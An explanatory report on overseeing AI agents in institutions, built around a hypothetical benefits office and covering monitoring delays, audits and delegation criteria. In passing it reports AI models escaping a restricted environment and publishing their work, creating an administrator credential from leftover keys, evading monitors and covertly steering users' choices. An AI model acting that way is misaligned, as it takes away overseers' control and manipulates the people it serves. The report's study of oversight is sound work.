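A team that is fully occupied in a normal week can't clear the backlog from even a small incident. The benefits office's automated reviewer produces about 46 flags a week. If caseworkers can read 50, they have room for only four extra. Suppose a fault in the income register produces 400 additional flags in one night. At four a week, clearing them takes 100 weeks, even though the backlog is less than a tenth the size of the one in the first example. If the office borrows enough staff to read 146 flags a week, clearing the backlog takes four weeks.

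The agent also keeps working while the flags wait. At 100,000 claims a year, it decides about 1,920 a week. If a new fault makes 5 percent of its decisions wrong, each week of delay adds about 96 wrong decisions. If the office responded as fast as OpenAI did in the September incident, the agent would decide about 32 more claims before it stopped, one or two of them wrongly. If the office took 84 days, as in the Medicare case, the agent would decide about 23,000 more, about 1,150 of them wrongly.

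So the office should stop the agent once it has confirmed a handful of errors with the same cause, even if it hasn't read the whole backlog. Caseworkers need the whole list only to repair the harm, and they can do that while the agent is switched off.

They can also read the most urgent flags first. If 250 of the 5,000 flags concern households that may lose their homes, they can finish those in five weeks instead of up to 100. And if 4,000 of the flags come from the same register failure, reading a few may reveal the cause. Software can then recalculate all 4,000 claims with the correct income, which leaves 1,000 flags, or 20 weeks of reading. Both shortcuts depend on correct sorting, and a household in an unusual situation may end up at the back of the queue.

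Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a lengthening wait at an AI company as a warning sign. An office could do the same with the age of its oldest unread flag, which is easy to measure even before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

### What can shorten the delay, and what it costs

The monitor can shorten the first delay by reading the agent's work sooner. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's monitors read a conversation within 30 minutes of its end. Waiting for the end works for short tasks but not for an agent that runs for days. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published its work on GitHub, a public site for code. A monitor that waited for the run to end would have read about the escape only after the work was public.

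Checking each action as it happens is faster, but OpenAI warns that single actions don't show where a long run is heading. The monitor could reread the whole run every few minutes, but that takes more computing. It would also have to judge unfinished work, so it would probably raise more false alarms.

The institution can shorten the second delay by keeping reviewers on call. The attack on Hugging Face happened largely over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. The benefits office could avoid paying for night shifts by letting the agent send letters and payments only in office hours, though some claimants would then get their decisions a day later.

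The third delay depends partly on who may stop the agent and whether they have the means. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt all runs of a given type, and it is working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers the alert. Work is lost whenever the alert is false. At the benefits office, stopping the agent for every flag would halt it about 46 times a week, and 77 percent of flags are false alarms. The office could instead hold only the flagged claim, and stop the whole agent when several flags point to the same fault. Holding flagged claims would still delay about 1,820 correct decisions a year.

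Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily remove what it left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential. In the benefits office, the agent might similarly have saved the wrong household size in a case file. If nobody corrects the file, the mistake will carry over into next year's claim.

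The office could also let the agent decide at once but delay when the decision takes effect. If every refusal letter is held for two days, the automated reviewer and the caseworkers can catch some errors before the household is harmed. The hold would delay the answer for the 30,000 refused households but not for the 70,000 approved ones. Holding outgoing documents would help even with the medical file. But a hold works only if someone reads the flags before it ends, and with a backlog the letters would go out unread.

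Some monitors block actions outright. Pistillo and colleagues note that these monitors generally block one action at a time, and that agents keep searching for another way. Stricter blocking would slow the agents' other work. It would slow the benefits agent less than a research agent that has to write and run its own programs, because the benefits agent has only a few tools with narrow purposes.

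Finally, AI systems could resolve the flags themselves. OpenAI calls for safeguards that work at the agents' speed, which people can't match. Pistillo and colleagues expect long review times to push companies towards letting AI systems stop jobs or withdraw access.

The benefits office can let the AI reviewer hold claims much more readily than dismiss flags. A wrong hold delays a correct decision, but if the reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the household stays without money and the case leaves the queue, so probably nobody will look at it again. Only dismissals reduce the caseworkers' reading, though, and the errors METR found in its AI analysts' work are a reason to have people reread a random sample of the dismissed flags. The reviewer would preferably use a different model from the agent's, since the same model may misread a rule in the same way.

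Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report flags resolved by AI separately, giving their share of all flags and how long they took to resolve. Otherwise the average can hide long delays. If an AI reviewer closes 90 percent of flags within a minute and caseworkers take ten days to close each of the rest, the office can truthfully report an average of about one day, even though every household whose flag went to a caseworker waited ten.

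## Read what outside auditors have found

The benefits office would measure its own coverage, detection rate and correction times, and it has an interest in good figures, so its ministry may want outsiders to check them. But audits can differ greatly, depending on whether the auditors examine the agent's decisions, the controls around it or the office's paperwork.

| Audit of | What auditors might do at the benefits office | What a clean result supports |
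|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Draw 300 claims at random and decide each one again | If all 300 were right, probably fewer than 1% of claims are wrong |
| Controls | Submit test claims with planted errors, try to pay more than the legal maximum, check who can change the eligibility rules | The checks worked when the auditors tried them |
| Paperwork | Read the risk assessment, the policies and the list of responsible staff | The office has the documents it is supposed to have |

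Only an audit of decisions could find claim 48213 itself. Auditors testing the controls might expose the same weakness if they thought to plant a test case with a missing child, but someone reading only the policies would never find it.

Paperwork still matters, because if nobody has written down who may stop the agent, staff may lose hours working that out during an incident. Paperwork is also much quicker to check. An auditor can ask hundreds of system owners whether they have a risk assessment, while deciding a sample of claims again takes weeks and covers one system. The broadest audits therefore tend to reveal the least about whether any decision was right.

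Michigan went back and reviewed the decisions behind its fraud findings, but the agency did this itself. National audit offices have so far looked mostly at controls and paperwork.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Dutch government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms when its auditors began looking at them. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) called for better scrutiny and quality control of the more complex algorithms. The auditors also developed a framework of requirements in consultation with government organisations.

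They then checked whether nine algorithms, each from a different organisation, met those requirements. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the auditors chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and types of algorithm. Some were simple, such as one that finds the address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated a decision, such as whether an applicant is medically fit to drive.

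*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three algorithms passed: the fitness-to-drive system, the traffic-fine algorithm and one that checks whether benefit payments are in order.

Of the six algorithms that failed, the one for housing benefit is most like the benefits office's agent. The Dutch agency lets it pay automatically when an application meets all the conditions. If the application doesn't, or the algorithm can't determine whether it does, an official decides, so a person makes every refusal.

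The auditors objected to its IT general controls, the protections that any computer system needs, such as limits on who can log in and change data. The state pension and business support algorithms had the same problem. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is serious because one unauthorised change could affect thousands of payments, but it doesn't show that any tenant received the wrong amount.

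The remaining three failed on several counts. The police had not checked their crime forecasting system for bias. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office also had no independent way to verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, so it didn't know whether it did. Of these findings, this one is the most closely related to the quality of decisions.

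The State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because it seemed at odds with her intentions. An institution that relies on an audit should look for the audited body's reply, and later for evidence that it did what it promised.

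The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The auditors deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so six failures out of nine is not a failure rate for Dutch government algorithms as a whole. Their later work covered far more systems in much less depth. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments. Around half had no proper assessment of their dangers, and only 5 percent appeared in the official register. These figures show whether the systems were assessed and registered, but don't measure how well they work.

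### AI at the Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined whether the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had effective arrangements to support its adoption of AI. In its February 2025 report, the ANAO counted 43 models that the ATO had built and was using in May 2024. It looked more closely at the 14 that had gone into use since July 2023 and at a group of models for work-related expenses.

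The auditors concluded that the arrangements were "partly effective". The tax office's own rules required a data ethics assessment for each model, but 74 percent of the models in use did not have a completed assessment. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 recent models. The expenses models had some monitoring, but the reports didn't include a baseline, so a reader could not tell what difference the models had made.

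The lack of monitoring is more worrying than the lack of ethics assessments. A model that was never assessed might still be fair, but if nobody monitors it, the tax office may not notice when it goes wrong.

The Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven recommendations, both in the audit report and in its *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). The recommendations include completing the ethics assessments and specifying what would make its AI reproducible and auditable. The office already had a project to monitor all its models, due to finish in December 2026, two and a half years after the auditors counted them. It also described itself as a leading agency for data governance in the Australian public service. If that is true, other agencies may have weaker governance.

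The auditors did not establish whether the models gave correct results. The Auditor-General says in her foreword that her office will focus on governance while it develops the skills to test how AI tools work in practice. The tax office was the first agency audited in this line of work, so later audits may go further. The 74 percent figure measures missing assessments and is not an error rate.

### Enforcement of New York's hiring law

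Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates that they use such a tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined whether the department had an effective system for enforcing it between July 2023 and June 2025.

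DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that auditors in December 2025 called enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

Part of this was an audit of decisions made by the department's staff, not by an algorithm. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed. The department had found one. If the auditors were right every time, the department had caught about 6 percent of the violations. Nobody has proved the 17, but even if half of them turned out not to be violations, the department would have missed most of the real ones.

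The auditors also tested how the city handled complaints by calling its 311 hotline themselves. N'dure reports in a post about the law that 75 percent of the test calls failed. This is the simplest kind of seeded test, and the benefits office could copy it by having someone phone in an invented complaint about a refusal.

The hardest problem was that the department relied on what employers disclosed. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish a bias audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. An employer that hides its tool can therefore look the same to the department as one without a tool.

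The city promised improvements, and the auditors made 13 recommendations. A later audit by the Comptroller found a similar weakness in the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson replied that the city was reviewing the recommendations and that its March report had documented a record number of tools. The city would need to know roughly how many tools it has to tell whether that record is good news.

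### What practitioners told NIST

The auditors in these cases had no agreed method for checking AI in use. In their March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues describe how unsettled the field is. They surveyed practitioners and literature but did not inspect any deployed system.

They started with 23 papers, which they used to draft a set of categories. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. By following citations and participants' suggestions, they expanded the literature to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted quotations from the workshops by topic, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples for the benefits office:

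| Category | Question | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are refusals as accurate as before the last update? |
| Operational | Does it provide a consistent service? | Did the backup process run properly last night? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, with good outputs? | Do claimants understand the letters? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can an applicant hide instructions to the agent in a form? |
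| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does the office delete personal data on time? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Have some families stopped applying? |

An office can do well in one category without knowing how well it does in another. For example, an agent that answers every claim within a minute may still refuse households that qualify.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, lists among the main gaps a lack of trusted guidelines and poor sharing of information, including about incidents. Researchers have also done too little work on how people and AI systems influence each other over time, how to detect deceptive behaviour, and how to measure benefits to people. Institutions struggle to hire qualified staff, and competition discourages companies from spending time on oversight.

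Experts raised these problems, and the survey can't show how often each one causes harm. Participants suggested some of the papers, so topics that interest them may appear too often.

Practitioners also asked how monitoring relates to auditing, which NIST lists as an open question. One workable division is for the benefits office to monitor its agent continuously and for an auditor to check from time to time whether that monitoring is reliable. The auditor would therefore need to test the office's figures as well as read them, for example by drawing a fresh sample.

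### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers of AI developers have mostly worked by invitation. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times in 2026. For most of these reviews, Anthropic wrote an argument that a particular risk was low, and METR judged whether the evidence supported that argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including the parts it planned to leave out of the public version. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

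METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers had also seen material that was not public. The risk could still have been low, since METR was judging the argument for it. In Zhao's terms, the verdict resembles "undecidable" more than "contradicted". METR published an original and an updated version of the review, and the update anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

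A milder review in October questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An institution could reasonably accept that conclusion for now, but it should not assume that the same method will give the right answer for the next model.

These reviews tested written arguments, while METR's exercise inside Anthropic, in which a researcher got past the company's monitors, tested actual controls. Both are useful, but even a sound written argument can't replace an attempt to break the controls it describes.

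### The November assessment and its missing evidence

For its next study, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

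This finding is about speed, so it doesn't show whether any agent decided correctly. But METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal data, which nobody could do from the public report alone. After reading the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, METR said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

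METR found that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which is compatible with METR's. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders can check only part of METR's result, because they can't recalculate the 1.9 without the unreleased scores.

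METR was also unsure about much of what it did see. It estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from the use of AI, with a wide margin. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real progress. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but, according to Infobae, had no confidence in this conclusion. thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles.

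According to METR's statement on the redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and acknowledged that the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

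Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would worsen the risks. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing it.

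His reasons are plausible, and they justify keeping the evidence from the public and from competitors, but they are weaker grounds for keeping it from a second outside reviewer who promises confidentiality. METR was in effect that reviewer in the sabotage review, since it saw the parts that Anthropic had cut. When METR was the author in November, its readers had no such reviewer.

Redactions don't always weaken an audit this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader should look for a statement like this before relying on any audit with missing passages. Without one, the reader can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or the main finding.

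### Access, independence and payment

Auditors need the evidence, the freedom to report what they find, and income that doesn't depend on pleasing the organization they audit, but few auditors of AI have all three.

National audit offices are highly independent. The Dutch auditors chose which nine algorithms to audit, and the police could not prevent an unwelcome result by hiring someone else. But the Australian office did not yet have the skills to test the models. METR has technical skills, and it obtained what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's data. However, that access depended on an invitation from Anthropic, which could decide not to invite METR again.

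According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it when the report came out. Anthropic has also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement that McCandlish describes as separate from METR's study.

METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. But AI companies have given it free model access and tokens, which are worth a lot, as the $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face analysis shows. A reviewer might soften a report to keep such support. There is little sign that METR did, given its critical verdict in May and its statement that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. thezvi also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the November result did not simply confirm what the reviewers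 already believed.

For the benefits office, access would matter most when the auditors draw their sample. Suppose 900 of its 30,000 refusals are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about nine wrong refusals, so the auditors would estimate an error rate of 3 percent. But suppose the office first sets aside 1,000 files with open complaints because staff are still working on them, and that 600 of the wrong refusals are in those files. A sample of 300 from the remaining 29,000 would contain about three wrong refusals, so the auditors would report 1 percent, even though nobody had lied to them.

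The auditors should therefore draw the sample themselves from the mailing contractor's list. It would also help if the ministry chose and paid them, because an auditor paid by the office may worry about getting the next contract. The office will need to keep claimants' details out of the public report, but this won't give it a veto over the findings as long as the auditors can publish the number of errors and state what they had to leave out. The ministry could then have a second auditor read the full files.

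### What audit laws make auditors test

A law that requires an audit also determines what the auditors look for. Local Law 144 requires a bias audit, which compares how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether the tool finds good employees. A tool that picked candidates at random would select every group at about the same rate and could pass.

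The benefits office's agent could pass such a test too. If it left out one child from every large family's claim, and large families were equally common in all the groups the auditors compared, the refusal rates would look fair.

Lawmakers have relied more on disclosure for the most advanced AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. As passed, it did not require them to commission an independent audit. Pistillo and colleagues found in November 2026 that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to involve government assessors or embedded outside evaluators in examining how they delegate work to AI agents. They want lawmakers to make clear that risk assessments must cover this delegation,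 and to give independent examiners access to it. They also report that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting on what share of AI research work agents do.

Lawmakers can go further and require an outside auditor to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. This would reveal broken promises, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to keep better records. But the company decides what to promise. If its framework commits it to reviewing "a sample" of its agents' activity, reading 50 transcripts a week may be enough to comply.

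The same would happen at the benefits office if its framework required only that a caseworker read every flagged refusal within two working days. An auditor could confirm from the case system that caseworkers had met the deadline all year. The office would pass the audit even if the automated reviewer had never flagged claim 48213 and the household was still without its money.

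## Decide how much to delegate

For each kind of action, the benefits office can leave the work to staff, have the agent prepare it for a caseworker's approval, or let the agent act alone. It has good grounds for letting the agent act alone if it can meet seven criteria:

| Criterion | What the office has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Stated claims | It has written down what the agent must get right, which records would settle that, and what would count against it |
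| 2. A second writer for consequential actions | Every letter and payment appears on a list that the agent and its harness can't change |
| 3. Measured detection | Planted errors and random samples show what share of wrong decisions review finds |
| 4. Remedy before irreversible harm | Corrections reach people within the repair window for that kind of mistake |
| 5. Outside access | An auditor can draw its own sample and publish the number of errors |
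| 6. Lower expected loss than the alternative | The agent's errors, including undetected ones, cost less than those of the staff it would replace |
| 7. Triggers for withdrawal | Written limits stop the agent when results get worse, and staff can take over |

The office should work through these in order, because the later ones need results from the earlier ones. It can't estimate the cost of undetected errors until it has measured how often it detects errors, and it can't measure that for letters that aren't on any list.

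It should also apply them to each kind of action separately, because it might meet all seven for ordinary payments but fail the fourth for medical files.

### Comparing the agent's errors with the staff's

Suppose an undetected error costs 2,000 euros on average and a corrected one costs 200. If caseworkers decide all 100,000 claims, they make 1,500 errors a year and the office catches 450. The agent makes 1,000 errors, and review finds 442 of them when 92 percent of decisions leave a record.

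expected loss = (corrected errors × 200) + (undetected errors × 2,000)

| Who decides | Errors | Corrected | Undetected | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,500 | 450 | 1,050 | 2.19 million |
| Agent | 1,000 | 442 | 558 | 1.20 million |

The estimate that the agent saves about a million euros a year assumes that the 8,000 unrecorded decisions are wrong 1 percent of the time, like the recorded ones. Reviewers never see the unrecorded decisions, so each error among them costs the full 2,000 euros.

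| Share of unrecorded decisions that are wrong | Errors among them | Agent's total loss in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1.20 million |
| 5% | 400 | 1.84 million |
| 7.2% | 573 | 2.19 million |
| 10% | 800 | 2.64 million |
| 100% | 8,000 | 17.04 million |

The agent costs more than the staff once more than about 7 percent of the unrecorded decisions are wrong. A slow income register could cause this in a single evening. If it leads to 1,000 wrong refusals that nobody logs, the agent's loss for the year rises to about 3.2 million euros.

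The office can test this by having caseworkers re-decide 41 randomly chosen claims from the gap. If they find no errors, the office can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 7.2 percent of the decisions in the gap are wrong. At an hour per claim, the test takes one person about a week. An office that doesn't know how good its unrecorded decisions are should run this test before refusing to delegate for that reason.

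The sample can't include the 3,000 decisions from the branch that bought its own agent, because they aren't on any list. If the other 5,000 unrecorded decisions are wrong 1 percent of the time, the branch's agent would have to get about 17 percent of its claims wrong to cancel the main agent's advantage. That is a high error rate, but head office can't rule it out for a system it doesn't know about.

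The average cost per error can also mislead. Suppose an undetected wrong refusal costs 4,000 euros and an undetected wrong grant costs 500. If the staff's 1,050 undetected errors are 450 refusals and 600 grants, they still cost 2.1 million euros, or 2,000 each. But if all 558 of the agent's undetected errors are refusals, its total loss is about 2.32 million, more than the staff's, even though the agent makes a third fewer errors. The office should therefore estimate the loss separately for refusals and grants.

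The comparison so far leaves out wages. Delegation might free 95,000 hours of staff time a year, after subtracting the hours spent reading flags and samples. At 30 euros an hour, that time is worth 2.85 million euros. If the office counted this saving, the agent would come out better in the comparison until about 25 percent of the unrecorded decisions were wrong, or 2,000 undetected errors. But the office would keep the savings while households bore much of the loss from the errors. The office should therefore report the two amounts separately and delegate only if the loss from errors also falls.

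### Whether staff face the same standard

A supporter of the agent could fairly object that the seven criteria hold it to a standard its human predecessors never met. Few offices plant errors in their caseworkers' files or compare every letter with an outside list. Human involvement does not guarantee quality, either. In Michigan, the agency's review overturned 44 percent of the unappealed fraud findings in which staff had taken part.

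This objection is right about the sixth criterion. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the alternative, and the office has to measure both in the same way. If it finds the agent's errors by having two caseworkers re-decide a random sample, it should do the same with a sample of staff decisions. Otherwise the agent may seem to make more errors only because its decisions were checked more thoroughly. The 1,500 staff errors in the example would be a poor basis for comparison if they came only from complaints.

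The objection is weaker for the other criteria, because an agent's errors are more likely than caseworkers' errors to share a cause. If one of 60 caseworkers misreads the rule on foster children, only her claimants get wrong decisions, and a family that applies again may get someone else. If the agent misreads the rule, every foster family gets the same wrong decision every time it applies.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to assess "aggregate" risk, which arises when several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods and could go wrong together. A ministry would have the same problem if all its benefits offices bought the same agent.

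Errors that share a cause can make the agent's losses higher than the staff's. Suppose the agent makes its usual 1,000 errors a year in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth it misreads a rule and gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong. If review catches the usual share of errors, that year costs about 12 million euros. The ten-year average is then 2.3 million euros a year, slightly more than the staff's 2.19 million. A trial in a normal year would not reveal this risk.

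If the office stops the agent four weeks after the fault begins, the bad year costs about 2 million and the ten-year average falls to 1.3 million. Errors with one cause are also easier to repair, because once someone finds the cause, software can recalculate all the affected claims. Correlated errors are therefore a strong reason not to delegate without a way to stop the agent, but a much weaker reason not to delegate at all. This doesn't hold for a fault that the reviewers share, because they might not notice it for years.

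Staff can share a mistake too, as Michigan's caseworkers did when they all averaged wages over a quarter. But a caseworker can notice that a rule produces absurd results and complain to a colleague. The office would need to replace that informal check, for example by having caseworkers decide some claims of every type themselves.

### Whether a person should approve every decision

Many institutions would prefer to have the agent propose each decision and a caseworker approve it. Unlike review afterwards, this lets the caseworker stop a wrong refusal before it does harm. The mailing contractor could enforce the approval step by rejecting any letter without a recorded approval.

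But it works only if the caseworker notices the error. At ten minutes per claim, she approves about 42 claims in a seven-hour day. If 1 percent are wrong, she comes across a wrong one about every two and a half days, after roughly a hundred correct ones.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people do this job badly and get worse at it. They describe several tendencies:

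- Automation bias: people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.
- Anchoring: people agree with a system's answer more often if they see it before forming their own.
- Approval fatigue: people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they are approving.
- Loss of skill: people who rarely do a task themselves become less able to recognise when someone else has done it wrong.

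The last of these goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. She called it an irony that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared for the situations where they are most needed.

Even experienced reviewers may trust an agent too readily. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on professional programmers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A caseworker could similarly assume that claim 48213 was handled correctly because all four steps are labeled "Allowed".

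Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programming, essay writing and older kinds of automation, so it can't show how many wrong refusals a caseworker would miss. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial that is closer to the situation of someone who approves proposals. In that trial, people chose the option their agent had covertly favoured 86 percent of the time, but Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have chosen it without the agent. If there were two equally good options, people would have chosen it about half the time anyway, and the agent's influence would be smaller than the 86 percent suggests.

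The benefits office can work out how good its approvers need to be. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and a rejected proposal takes up the caseworker's time but does no other harm.

| Wrong proposals that caseworkers reject | Loss in euros |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 million |
| 40% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 0.4 million |

Having caseworkers approve proposals in advance gives better results than reviewing decisions afterwards only if they reject more than about 40 percent of the wrong proposals. Approval also takes about 16,700 hours a year, roughly seven times the 2,370 hours needed to read flags. The extra hours are probably worth it if caseworkers reject 80 percent of the wrong proposals, but if they reject only 20 percent, the office pays for those hours and gets a worse result.

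Pistillo and colleagues suggest finding out by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the approvers override. They propose this test for the most consequential decisions at AI companies, but it would suit the benefits office just as well. An office that hasn't run such a test has no grounds for assuming that approval is safer.

The office can also make approval more effective. For the claims that matter most, a caseworker could decide before seeing the agent's answer. This removes the anchoring but takes the full hour. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying task. They also recommend that developers add deliberate pauses at important points. For example, the software could require the caseworker to type in the household size from the form before the approve button becomes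 active. In claim 48213, she would have typed four, and the software would have shown her that the agent had used three.

### What existing rules require

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, the memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as access to employment. It presumes AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding claims for critical government benefits.

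FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the minimum practices for such uses, which include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and an appeal process. The impact assessment has to compare the AI with the agency's existing process, which is close to the sixth criterion. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review the assessment, which is useful but less independent than an outside audit. The memorandum doesn't require a second writer or a measured detection rate.

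Human review can take a system out of the high-impact category. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that, as a result, AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category.

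This is reasonable if the review is real. An official who reads every application herself has made her own decision, whatever the AI suggested, and OPM says that relying solely on an AI summary doesn't count. But a tired official who clicks "approve" leaves the same record as a careful one. If an agency counts both as independent review, its system is exempt from the extra safeguards because of a check that may not work. OPM's test would be much stronger if agencies had to measure how often officials reject planted errors.

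Banks have long had detailed rules about relying on models. For 15 years the main document was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. New guidance, SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. According to a Federal Reserve letter, SR 26-2 also supersedes SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

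The new guidance still contains ideas that would help the benefits office, such as "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The last condition is easy to neglect. A junior analyst who finds claim 48213 but can't get the agent stopped doesn't meet it.

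The guidance also tells banks to spend more effort on models that affect larger portfolios or serve more important purposes. It describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and adjusting or rebuilding the model if it stays outside set performance limits. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank that needs to use a model before then should consider limiting how it uses the model or monitoring it more closely.

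None of this binds a bank that delegates to an AI agent. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and a bank that doesn't follow it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they set rules, banks have to choose their own controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents.

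An institution shouldn't count on insurance to cover losses that its controls fail to prevent. According to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage for generative AI. The report also found that related US lawsuits grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so high partly because little generative AI was in use in 2021, so there were few lawsuits to begin with.

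Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems and, like the logging rules, will apply to the benefits agent from December 2027. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires that overseers can monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse those outputs. They add that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do this at each decision.

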